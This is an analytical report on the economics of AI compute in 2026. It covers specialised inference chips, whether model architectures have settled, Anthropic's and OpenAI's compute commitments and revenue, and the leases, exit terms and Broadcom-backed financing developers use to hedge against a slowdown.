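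Frozen v2's projected advantage is in tokens per unit of power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of each token. Epoch AI estimates capital costs at $44 billion per gigawatt, or $8.8 billion a year when spread over five years. A gigawatt of electricity for a year costs about $600 million at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. Cutting the electricity bill by 90% would therefore reduce the cost of each token by only about 6%.

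The benefit is much larger if power limits how much hardware the company can install. The same site and power supply would then produce 6 to 10 times as many tokens. If Frozen v2 hardware cost the same per watt as ordinary hardware, the cost per token would fall by the same factor. Frozen v2 hardware could cost three times as much per watt, which is possible for chips that devote a lot of silicon to memory. The cost per token would then fall about fourfold with a tenfold efficiency gain, and 2.5-fold with a sixfold gain.

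However large the chip's advantage turns out to be, it should last longer than HC1's because the chip can load new weights. Many of the gains that make AI cheaper come from new weights. In Epoch AI's comparison, GPT-5.2 needed far fewer output tokens than o4-mini to reach a similar score on FrontierMath. OpenAI has not disclosed how the two models' architectures differ. If they were the same, a chip with that architecture built in could have loaded GPT-5.2's weights and kept the entire saving in tokens, while a chip with o4-mini's weights built in would still have produced the longer outputs.

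So Frozen v2 should be compared with a TPU that runs the same version of Gemini. Better training helps both equally, and only better hardware closes the gap. If TPU efficiency improved by 30% a year, a sixfold advantage would last almost seven years. If it doubled every year, the advantage would last 2.6 years from 2026 and run out soon after the chip's planned launch. Either way, Frozen v2 becomes obsolete if Google changes the architecture, but not if it only changes the weights, which is what made the original Frozen obsolete.

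### Fixing less

The start-up Etched made a weaker commitment. Its Sohu chip, announced in 2024, runs only transformers, but they can differ in size and weights. Etched claimed that a server with eight of these chips could produce more than 500,000 tokens a second from Llama 70B. In exchange, the chip can't run recommender systems or many image models. It would become useless only if developers moved away from transformers, but a smaller change could still make it less useful. For example, a chip designed for models that use all their weights for every token might run a mixture-of-experts model poorly, because that model needs a different balance of arithmetic, memory and communication.

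*Exstill* (2026) describes a chip that nobody has yet measured in silicon. The design fixes more of the model in hardware than Etched does, but still lets the developer load new weights. *Exstill* claims that the arithmetic needed for a token is a fraction of a percent of what a GPU spends on it, and that the rest goes to being general-purpose and moving data. It proposes choosing the model's architecture and the chip together. The developer would then use distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, to make several specialised models that share that architecture. These would handle the quick jobs around a frontier model, whose own architecture could change every year without making the chips obsolete.

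The designs make these bets:

| Chip | Built in permanently | Owner can still change | What has to last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etched Sohu | the general form of a transformer | size, weights | transformers as the leading type of model |
| Exstill | one architecture | weights | a use for models of that architecture |
| Frozen v2, as reported | part of Gemini's architecture | weights | Google's use of that architecture |
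| Taalas HC1 | architecture and weights | small adapters, context length | demand for one particular model |

A capability plateau would help HC1 because customers would have less reason to want a newer model. But it would not be enough, because a smaller model of the same quality could still eliminate the chip's cost advantage. HC1 can also succeed without a plateau if enough customers keep using one model for a task it does well. Frozen v2 depends only on model architecture no longer changing much. Continued progress would make it more valuable, as long as the progress came through new weights.

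### Have architectures settled?

Leading language models were transformers in 2023, and most still are. Google described Gemini 1.5 as a mixture-of-experts transformer in February 2024 and described Gemini 3 in much the same way in November 2025. But these descriptions include very little of what a chip designer would need, and OpenAI and Anthropic disclose even less. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from open models.

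DeepSeek's models are the best argument for fixing an architecture in a chip. The company released V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning version, R1, a month later, with the same architecture and new weights. Sinha and colleagues found that R1 could carry out far more steps in a single turn than V3. A chip with V3's architecture built in would have gained one of the biggest advances of the past few years just by loading the new weights.

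But the details change quickly. In September 2025, nine months after V3, DeepSeek released a version with sparse attention, which uses only selected earlier tokens. In January 2025, MiniMax replaced ordinary attention in most layers of its model with a kind that needs less computation, and in October it switched back.

Meta kept its design for longer. Its 70-billion-weight models had nearly the same dimensions from Llama 2 in July 2023 to Llama 3.3 in December 2024, apart from a larger vocabulary and room for longer inputs. Meta then switched to a mixture of experts with Llama 4 in April 2025. A two-year project to build a chip for the earlier architecture, started when Llama 2 came out, would have delivered its first chips in July 2025, three months after the switch.

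*Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), a survey of the field, points out that specialised chips depend heavily on a stable workload because they have long design cycles and large fixed costs. If Google fixes Frozen v2's design in 2027, deploys it in 2028 and wants three years of use, Gemini's architecture has to last four years, until 2031. None of the open designs above lasted half that long without a significant change.

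Google has two advantages over an outside chipmaker. It decides what Gemini's architecture will be, so it can keep the old one if the chip saves more than a new architecture would. If the chip cut the cost of running a model fourfold, for instance, Google could pass up a new architecture that only halved the cost on TPUs. It could also move its newest model to TPUs and use the Frozen chips for an older or smaller one.

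Google can also choose which parts of the model to fix in hardware. Most of the changes since 2023 have affected attention or the way a model selects its experts. Developers have a strong reason to keep changing attention because agents' long histories make it computationally demanding. The large multiplications inside each layer have changed much less in kind, although their sizes vary between models. A chip that hard-wired the pattern of those multiplications and left attention programmable would probably remain usable for several generations of Gemini. It would also save less energy than a chip that fixed everything, so the projected 6- to 10-fold gain may depend on which parts Google fixes, which it has not yet decided.

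## How much hardware should a developer order when it cannot know whether progress will last?

Chips that can load new models protect a developer if models change, but not if customers want less computing than the developer has bought. Dario Amodei has explained in unusual detail how Anthropic tries to decide how much computing to buy.

### The cone of uncertainty

At the New York Times' DealBook Summit in December 2025, Amodei called the range of revenue Anthropic might earn a "cone of uncertainty". According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, he said revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $8–10 billion by the end of 2025. He didn't know whether the next year would bring $20 billion or $50 billion, but he already had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. Anthropic would lose customers to competitors if it bought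 too little and might go bankrupt if it bought too much, and its profit margins determined how big a mistake it could survive. It therefore tried to buy an amount it could pay for even in the "10th percentile scenario", an outcome so poor that only one in ten would be worse.

Two months later, Amodei went through the numbers with Patel. Anthropic began 2026 with about $10 billion of annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a full year). If that grew tenfold each year, it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. A developer that trusted the trend could then order $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over five years. But Amodei said that if revenue reached only $800 billion, no hedge could save the company.

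The table works out his example for three order sizes. It uses the ratio from his simplified account of an AI company's profits, in which half the compute goes to training, so each dollar of compute can support up to $1.50 of revenue. It leaves out staff costs and savings.

| What customers want to buy in a year | Order of $100 billion a year | Order of $300 billion a year | Order of $1 trillion a year |
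|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion (growth a year late) | breaks even | loses $200 billion | loses $900 billion |
| $250 billion (fivefold growth) | earns $50 billion, turns away $100 billion of sales | loses $50 billion | loses $750 billion |
| $800 billion | earns $50 billion, turns away $650 billion | earns $150 billion, turns away $350 billion | loses $200 billion |
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth) | earns $50 billion, turns away $850 billion | earns $150 billion, turns away $550 billion | breaks even |

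Amodei's $800 billion case looks so bad because the company spends all its expected revenue on compute. At the ratio above, $667 billion of compute would support $1 trillion of revenue, and a company that ordered that much would still make $133 billion if revenue reached only $800 billion. Lenders might also cover a $200 billion loss if sales were still multiplying every year. The first two rows are a better argument for caution. Fivefold growth would be extraordinary in any other industry, yet it would leave a company that bought $1 trillion of compute $750 billion short in a single year.

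The table understates the cost of ordering too little, because it covers only one year. The customers a developer turns away pay its rivals, who can then afford bigger orders the next time. Still, the developer that ordered too little stays in business and can order more later.

Anthropic ordered too little compute. By late May 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $47 billion, close to the top of Amodei's range with seven months of the year left (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, 2026). Anthropic made up the shortfall with expensive short-term contracts, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) put these purchases at $5.0 billion in a single quarter. If short-term compute cost 50% more than long-term compute, the premium would be about $1.7 billion, in a quarter when Anthropic took in roughly $17 billion. That is expensive but far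 from ruinous, although it doesn't include the business lost when customers left because Anthropic cut their quotas.

### Patel's objection

Amodei's doubts are about how quickly revenue will follow capability. He told Patel he was 90% confident that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most kinds of intellectual work. He thought there was about an even chance of getting there in one to three years. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one, two or even five years later. Even if an AI could invent cures for every disease, getting them to patients would still depend on factories, regulators and doctors, and people are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the vaccine was invented.

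Patel did not think this justified such modest orders. He reasoned that people earn roughly $50 trillion a year in wages, so a data centre that could do the work of human geniuses would be worth almost any price. If banks and drug companies were slow to use them, the developer could have the AI geniuses start their own companies or work on better AI. Patel argued that on Amodei's timetable, a developer should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029 at the latest. He concluded that Amodei's spending would suit someone who thought the world was ten years away from earning trillions from AI.

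Amodei replied that this was not his view, and that he found it hard to imagine AI revenue failing to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. He gave several reasons for ordering less anyway:

- Nobody could supply $10 trillion of compute in 2027, because the world doesn't make that much.
- If the geniuses arrived in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a company that had paid for the earlier date would be bankrupt before it could use them.
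- The industry as a whole was already building what Patel asked for. Amodei estimated that it would add 10–15 gigawatts in 2026 and triple that each year, reaching about 300 in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to trillions of dollars.

The last of these is the weakest. At Epoch AI's estimate of $44 billion in capital costs per gigawatt, 300 gigawatts would cost about $13 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's current economic output. Amodei said later in the same interview that compute can't keep tripling for long, because the economy won't grow nearly that fast.

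The second point alone is enough to answer Patel, though. Suppose a developer thinks the technology has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and that if it does, revenue has an even chance of following in time to pay the bills. A trillion-dollar order then has a one-in-four chance of paying off. Someone can believe transformative AI is probably very close and still decline to place that order. Assigning the geniuses to AI research would not help much, since suppliers want to be paid before the research earns anything.

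Patel was right that Anthropic's spending would suit a person with slower expectations. It also suits Amodei's, so it is poor evidence for either.

### OpenAI's larger orders

OpenAI has ordered much more hardware than Anthropic. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026) reports that OpenAI made deals with Nvidia, Broadcom, Oracle and AMD in 2025 for more than 30 gigawatts, while Anthropic reportedly plans for at least ten. Amodei told Patel that some of his competitors seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet". He didn't name them, but The Decoder took the remark as a jab at OpenAI.

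In a November 2025 post, Sam Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected its annualised revenue to grow to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He thought OpenAI was more likely to have too little compute than too much, and that a shortage would be the more serious danger. He and Amodei recognised the same two possible mistakes but disagreed about which was worse.

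The reported totals have changed since then. In February 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By December, its commitments through the end of the decade stood at about $750 billion, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean account of Wall Street Journal reporting. The three figures cover different periods and may not count the same things, so they don't clearly show whether OpenAI has expanded its plans or cut them back.

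EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic has now committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. About half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. The next table spreads each company's commitments evenly from October 2026 to the end of 2030 and compares them with its revenue.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
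|---|---|---|
| Commitments to the end of 2030 | $452 billion | about $750 billion |
| Average per year | $106 billion | $176 billion |
| Annualised revenue, autumn 2026 | about $68 billion | about $50 billion |
| Yearly commitments as a multiple of revenue | 1.6 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's revenue would therefore have to grow to about 1.6 times its current level just to cover the average year's bill, while OpenAI's would have to grow to 3.5 times. The real gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full and OpenAI normally doesn't. In September, people briefly put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $70 billion. KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion* then reported that the company had given investors that lower figure, and Axios reported that the $70 billion figure had counted partners' sales the way Anthropic does. Starting from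 $70 billion, OpenAI's revenue would have to grow to 2.5 times its level.

OpenAI's revenue growth then stalled. Its annualised revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's internal expectations, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). It had grown by 50% between the second and third quarters (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*).

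In Forlini's account, the stall was partly due to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. But one of the GPT-6.2 models, Astra, had roughly tied for the highest score ever on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so OpenAI's revenue flattened just as its measured capability reached a new high. A buyer who had forecast the test scores perfectly could still have misjudged revenue. But this evidence covers only two months at one company, and competition may explain most of the stall. Google's new Neon model was taking market share at the time, and Anthropic had won many business customers.

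OpenAI answered that it was "still in the very early stages" of realising the technology's economic potential. It said annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter, though that was before the stall. Its advertising business, which it hopes to expand, brings in $3 billion a year at the current rate, about 6% of its total revenue. It also has more than $130 billion in cash, which it says allows it to plan for the long term. OpenAI expects to burn through $45 billion in 2026. At that rate the cash would last almost three years, but its compute bills are due to rise.

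Investors also seem to be getting more careful. Forlini reports that OpenAI has had trouble completing a $20 billion funding round even after lowering both its target and its valuation. A developer that orders hardware far ahead of its revenue has to keep raising money from investors to cover the difference, and this is hardest when revenue has just disappointed them.

### Zitron's case that AI is slowing down

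Ed Zitron, a technology writer and one of the AI industry's harshest critics, thinks companies are building more than customers will pay for. His argument in *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, June 2026) starts with the cost of the data centres that companies have planned. They had announced 190 gigawatts by February 2026, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that each gigawatt will cost $80–100 billion. Zitron estimates that lenders issue barely $250 billion of data-centre debt a year and would have to issue $500 billion to $1 trillion. He concludes that AI needs at least $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030 to survive.

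Zitron puts the cost of the planned data centres at $9.5–15 trillion, but the prices he takes from Huang imply $15–19 trillion, so his mistake understates his own case. However, he also assumes that every planned site will have to be paid for, although construction had not visibly begun at many of the sites due to open in 2026. If half the plans were dropped, the cost would also halve.

The claim in his title did not hold up well in the months after he made it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's share prospectus that its revenue for the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on the year before. OpenAI's 50% growth between the second and third quarters also came after his essay. Even with the later stall, OpenAI's annualised revenue had grown about 2.5-fold since the end of 2025. If demand had been falling in the summer,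 Anthropic would hardly have needed to pay a premium for billions of dollars' worth of extra compute.

His warning about what would happen if growth did stop is more persuasive. He counted $375 billion of compute and chip commitments by Anthropic and said it could pay for them only by reaching its projected revenue of $174 billion a year in 2029. Getting there from about $68 billion in the autumn of 2026 would take growth of less than 40% a year, which seems modest for a company that has been multiplying its sales. But by November its commitments were more than twice what he had counted.

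Anthropic's customers have committed to spend only a small fraction of what the company owes its suppliers, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Kahn reports that in June Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of business under contract but not yet delivered. The company told investors that it expects its growth rate to decline.

Zitron says the industry needs $3 trillion of revenue by the end of 2030, and Amodei expects it to be earning trillions before then. Their disagreement is over whether customers will pay that much. Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning at a rate of about $118 billion a year in the autumn of 2026. If the two had to supply the whole $3 trillion, their revenue would have to more than double every year for four years. Their recent annual growth has been faster, but November's figures for OpenAI show that it can pause suddenly.

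### Do orders reveal what a developer believes?

A developer that follows Amodei's rule bases its orders on how low its revenue might fall, not on the revenue it expects, so its orders show less about what it thinks of AI than people often assume. Suppose one developer thinks its revenue in two years will most likely be $300 billion and another thinks $100 billion, but both see a one-in-ten chance of earning less than $80 billion. If both follow the rule, they order the same amount of compute.

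In August 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis applied this kind of reasoning to Google, which had agreed to sell large numbers of its TPUs to Anthropic, a competitor of its own Gemini models. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) estimated that Anthropic would buy more than 20% of the TPUs Google shipped between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to the hundreds of thousands it already rented. They argued that developers who truly believed in AI were desperate for compute, and that Google must have "a fundamental lack of conviction" to sell so much of it on long contracts, with no way to get it back for its own researchers.

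Kan and colleagues had other evidence that Gemini was in trouble. Google had cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro, many of its best researchers had left, and its models had fallen to eighth or ninth place. Two days earlier, it had replaced the leadership of Google DeepMind. Kan and colleagues put the odds that a new team could return Google to the frontier at "basically zero", and they did not expect Gemini 4 to help.

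Gemini 4 went like this:

| Date (2026) | Model | Result on Artificial Analysis' index of overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 points on a new version of the index, first place |
| 19 November | Gemini 4 Neon | third place |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) ranked Google among the top three developers again, with Argon scoring 23 points higher than Google's previous large model. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Google first, less than twelve weeks after SemiAnalysis had nearly ruled that out. Carbon scored 9 points higher than Argon on the same version of Artificial Analysis' index.

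The lead was partial and brief. Carbon came second to Claude Opus 5.5 as a coding agent and trailed several models in office-style work, and at launch only selected users could try it. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* that Google's next release, Neon, ranked third. But even a brief or partial lead on a broad index shows that the forecast of almost zero was wrong.

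This does less damage to the argument about compute, because Google must have trained Gemini 4 mostly on chips it already had, whereas the sales run from the second half of 2026 to the end of 2027. If selling so many TPUs hurts Gemini, the effect should appear in its 2027 and 2028 models. The autumn results do show that a company can sell chips to a rival on this scale and still build a leading model.

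Google also had reasons to sell that have nothing to do with doubt:

- Cloud profits: by SemiAnalysis's own estimates, Gemini was earning $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026, while Google Cloud's sales of TPUs and outside AI services would approach $200 billion a year by the end of 2027. At the margins they expect, that would bring in around $75 billion of operating profit.
- Cost of capital: Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to spend up to $185 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*. Zitron notes that Google also sold $85 billion of new shares. A TPU that it sells to Anthropic brings in cash quickly, while one that it keeps for research may take years to pay for itself.
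- Supply limits: outside companies run the data centres that house the TPUs it sells. If Google was shorter of buildings and electricity than of chips, it could not have put all those TPUs to work on Gemini anyway.
- A stake in the buyer: Google has invested in Anthropic, so it gains if Anthropic does well.

Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, explained the sales more simply, saying that selling to competitors is natural for a "platform company". Kan and colleagues took this as a sign that he doesn't believe in transformative AI. He may not, but a believer running a cloud business would have the same incentive to sell. Kan and colleagues themselves write that short-term profits are what matter to Google's management, which would be enough to explain the sales regardless of how good management expects models to become.

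Some of the same explanations apply to buyers. A developer may order little because suppliers have nothing more to sell, or because lenders charge too much interest. It may also order a lot while risking less than the announced total. Cape Fear Advisors found that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements either depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or include termination rights.

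Anthropic's history is probably the best guide to what drives orders. In February 2026, when Amodei was defending his caution, he was already predicting a country of geniuses within a few years. By November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion. Annualised revenue was by then about seven times its level at the start of the year, and investors had supplied well over $100 billion in cash, so he could justify the commitments without becoming more optimistic about the models.

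## How do companies protect themselves against a slowdown?

Anthropic has promised to pay its suppliers more per year, on average, than its current annual revenue, so Amodei's rule of ordering only what the company could pay for in a bad year can't be its only protection. Anthropic and its competitors also look for chips that can do more than one job and contracts they can get out of, and they persuade other companies to take on part of the risk.

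### Chips that can change jobs

A developer that sees no point in training bigger models can move its GPUs or TPUs to serving customers. Anthropic has a lot of room to do this. Downing reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026, so in principle the company could have tripled its capacity for them without renting another chip.

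Companies also move chips to easier work as the chips age. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to the last model trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. For five designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Older designs had a median of 2.6 years. The sample is small, and it leaves out designs that developers had used in the previous seven months, since developers might use them again. Because these times are measured from the design's release, a buyer whose chips arrive 18 months later can expect about 2.4 years of frontier training from them, followed by a period of inference that Epoch AI didn't measure.

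This flexibility protects against a capability plateau as long as customers want more inference. It also helps in a compute slowdown, because a developer that can't get enough new chips can keep using its old ones. But if revenue levels off, customers won't pay for the extra output. And if architectures stop changing much, flexible chips become a disadvantage, because rivals with specialised chips can do the same work for less.

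### Several suppliers

Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. It told investors that it manages them as "a single, fungible pool" (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If one supplier delivers late, or a new architecture runs badly on one kind of chip, Anthropic can move some of the work to other chips. The chips can't be perfectly interchangeable, because each kind needs its own low-level software.

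Using several suppliers reduces the effect of a compute slowdown that starts with one manufacturer. It also makes a change of architecture less risky. If architectures settle, Anthropic can shift towards the chips that suit the architectures best. Using several suppliers doesn't help if revenue stops growing, because each of the big cloud companies charges its own minimum.

### Renting, and the price of leaving

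Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Leasing leaves the owner with the risk that the hardware will be worth little when the lease ends, but until then the tenant usually has to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

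The table combines the exit terms and end dates from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) with the newer minimums from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Runs until | How Anthropic can leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
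| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | the same, for a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | May 2033 | the same, and for capacity that Microsoft never delivers |
| SpaceXAI | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic pays the cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so it pays later if a data centre is late. But if Anthropic needs less capacity than it expected, it still has to pay the difference between its spending and its minimum commitments to Google and Amazon, with some exceptions.

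The SpaceXAI agreements are much easier to leave, which makes them useful protection against a revenue plateau. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found in *Anthropic and SpaceX* that they will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, and that Anthropic can't give notice before January 2027. The 90 days of notice would cost about $9 billion, and leaving would then save about $37 billion a year.

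But SpaceXAI can give the same notice. In a boom, it could take the chips back for its own models or ask for higher rent. When the deal was worth $1.25 billion a month, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The deal is now about two and a half times as large.

Most of Anthropic's other ways out of its commitments apply to later payments. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of its commitments are conditional or include termination rights, but they account for only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion it expects to pay in the year from October 2026. Some of the conditions also depend on the supplier. For instance, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Anthropic would no longer owe the money, but it might lose the chips just when it needed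 them.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the premium on short commitments helped turn Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 into an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations, without which it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion.

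### Letting out spare capacity

SpaceXAI takes the other side of this hedge by renting Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimated the original rent at up to $15 billion a year and thought Anthropic might be paying a large premium. In the third quarter of 2026, one customer provided $5.0 billion, or 34.5%, of the revenue of SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent company. SpaceX doesn't name the customer, but Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic.

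A company that owns chips can often rent them out and keep the right to take them back. Kan and colleagues believe that Meta and SpaceX both rent out capacity on terms that let them reclaim it for their researchers, which Google's TPU sales to Anthropic don't allow. Such terms let a company earn money from its chips while its own models are doing poorly and return to training if the models' prospects improve.

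Renting compute to a rival works best as a hedge when one company falls behind while the others keep growing. It can also pay well in a compute slowdown, when chips are scarce. But if revenue levelled off across the industry, Anthropic, SpaceXAI's tenant, would probably look for savings. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop its SpaceX contracts first, and SpaceX could then lose about a third of its revenue within a few months.

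### Ordering late and testing in small batches

Anthropic rents some data-centre space well in advance but puts off choosing the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain". Computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of a data centre's cost, so a developer that has committed only to the site risks about a third of the total. It can still respond to a new architecture, and it can order fewer chips if revenue disappoints.

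But a site is a longer commitment than the chips in it. Some of Anthropic's power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That will give it more control over what goes into them but make it harder to pull out.

Developers also need some protection in case architectures settle and competitors start using much cheaper specialised chips. A small trial, such as the one Google reportedly plans with Frozen v2, can provide it. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on inference hardware. It spends $500 million designing a specialised chip and another $500 million making a small batch, and each dollar of these chips does as much work as four dollars of ordinary hardware.

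- If the architecture lasts, the batch replaces $2 billion of ordinary hardware and the developer saves $1 billion after design costs. It can then order a much larger batch without waiting years for a design.
- If the architecture changes before the chips are useful, the developer loses $1 billion. Had it spent the whole year's budget on them, it would have lost $10.5 billion.

The trial is no help against a revenue plateau. It does little against a capability plateau either, unless the architecture also stops changing.

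### Who pays for Anthropic's TPUs

Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. It couldn't have paid for the hardware itself, and few lenders would have wanted to depend entirely on such a young company. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic got more than a gigawatt of TPUs anyway:

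1. A company created for the deal, AI XPV Platform, arranged to borrow $34.5 billion. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, joined by Blackstone and several global banks.
2. The company buys the TPU racks as they arrive, drawing the money in about 16 stages, and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's rent pays the interest and repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange for somebody to buy the racks. It then makes up what most of the lenders are still owed, to a reported maximum of $29 billion.

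The lenders fall into three groups:

| Debt | Amount | Interest | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

The A lenders are also repaid before the B lenders, so the 2.75-point gap in interest rates between A2 and B reflects both Broadcom's guarantee and the earlier repayment. On the $24 billion of A2 debt, that gap comes to $660 million a year, so the guarantee saves at most about that much.

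To see who would lose, suppose that Anthropic stopped paying while the company still owed all $34.5 billion, and that Broadcom had the racks sold. (The real debt would probably be smaller, since Anthropic starts repaying before the last racks arrive.)

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | A lenders lose | B lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | nothing | nothing | $2.5 billion |
| $15 billion | $15 billion | nothing | $4.5 billion |
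| nothing | $29 billion | $1 billion | $4.5 billion |

Broadcom owes the most when used TPUs are nearly worthless. That would be most likely after an industry-wide slump, when Broadcom would also be selling fewer new chips.

### Who pays for the buildings

Epoch AI found five data-centre projects to house the TPUs. Together, they had 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment and had borrowed about $15.2 billion. At each site, a developer with land and a power connection sets up a project company, which borrows the money and constructs the building. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished space and supplies it to Anthropic. Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent.

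The project companies at the Lake Mariner site borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75%. If the tenant, Fluidstack, misses its rent, Google can pay the rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for this guarantee, Google received rights to buy shares in the site's developer, TeraWulf. The guarantee takes effect only when the lease on a finished building begins, so until then lenders rely on TeraWulf's promise to complete the buildings.

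If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would lose its income first and might then default on its rent. If it did, Google would have to honor its guarantee, and lenders and the landlord would bear any losses the guarantee didn't cover. Fluidstack's initial lease at Lake Mariner lasts ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the TPUs, so Fluidstack may need new chips or a new tenant halfway through.

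### A bigger deal on harder terms

In October 2026, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to provide $63 billion for another set of Broadcom chips and networking equipment (KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*). Broadcom guarantees about $42 billion of it. Blackstone is putting $9 billion into the riskier, unguaranteed part. Anthropic had offered Blackstone a total return of more than 10% (Chang, 2026, *Anthropic offers Blackstone more than 10% return*). The B lenders in the earlier deal accepted 8.5% interest, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

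The deal nearly collapsed because some of the banks considered withdrawing, according to 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资*, which draws on Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reporting. Interest rates had risen, and these banks thought they would be paid too little for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the final weekend negotiating with them and agreed to higher rates and stronger protection against losses.

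Under the new guarantee, Broadcom owes at most 72.5% of the outstanding lease payments minus what the racks sell for. If Anthropic still owed $50 billion in lease payments and the racks sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay up to $16.25 billion.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. The October deal supports this, since lenders signed it even though it was almost twice as large as the previous one. But it also shows that credit can become scarce while Anthropic's revenue is still growing fast. The banks hope to pass on about $21 billion of their loans to bond investors, possibly in early 2027, which will test how much more of this debt investors want.

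The guarantees protect lenders against a revenue plateau, but Anthropic still owes its rent and could lose the chips if it stopped paying. The guarantees also let Anthropic take on larger commitments than lenders would otherwise have supported.

### Money for a bad year

Separately from the bank loans, Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of IOU, from Anthropic in place of cash rent, which could help Anthropic through a bad year. The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would become about $1.31 billion after three years at the lower rate.

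Google has promised Anthropic up to $20 billion more, but Zinner reports that Google can defer money tied to Anthropic's revenue targets. If its revenue stalled, Anthropic might not get this money when it most needed it. Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on new computing capacity coming into service, so delays in that capacity could also delay the money.

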